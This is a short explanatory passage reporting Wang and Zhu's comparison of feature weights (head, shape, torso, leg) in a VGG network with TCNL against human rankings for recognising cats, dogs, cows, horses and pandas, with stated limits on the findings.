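Wang and Zhu compared the feature weights of one network, VGG with TCNL, with weights based on people's rankings, for the task of recognising cats, dogs, cows, horses and pandas. The network's weights measure how sensitive its decision was to each feature. People gave the most weight to the head, at 0.44 compared with the network's 0.22. The network gave the most to shape, an edge drawing that overlaps the other three features, at 0.33 compared with people's 0.18. The torso had a weight of 0.22 for both, and the leg had 0.23 for the network and 0.16 for people. Wang and Zhu give no margins of error and did not test the cause of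 the difference. The VGG-11 version of the network labelled 82% of the study's mammal photographs correctly, but its accuracy on photographs from other sources is unknown. These results do not show how the network would perform if the head were hidden, or whether it is reliable enough for any particular use.
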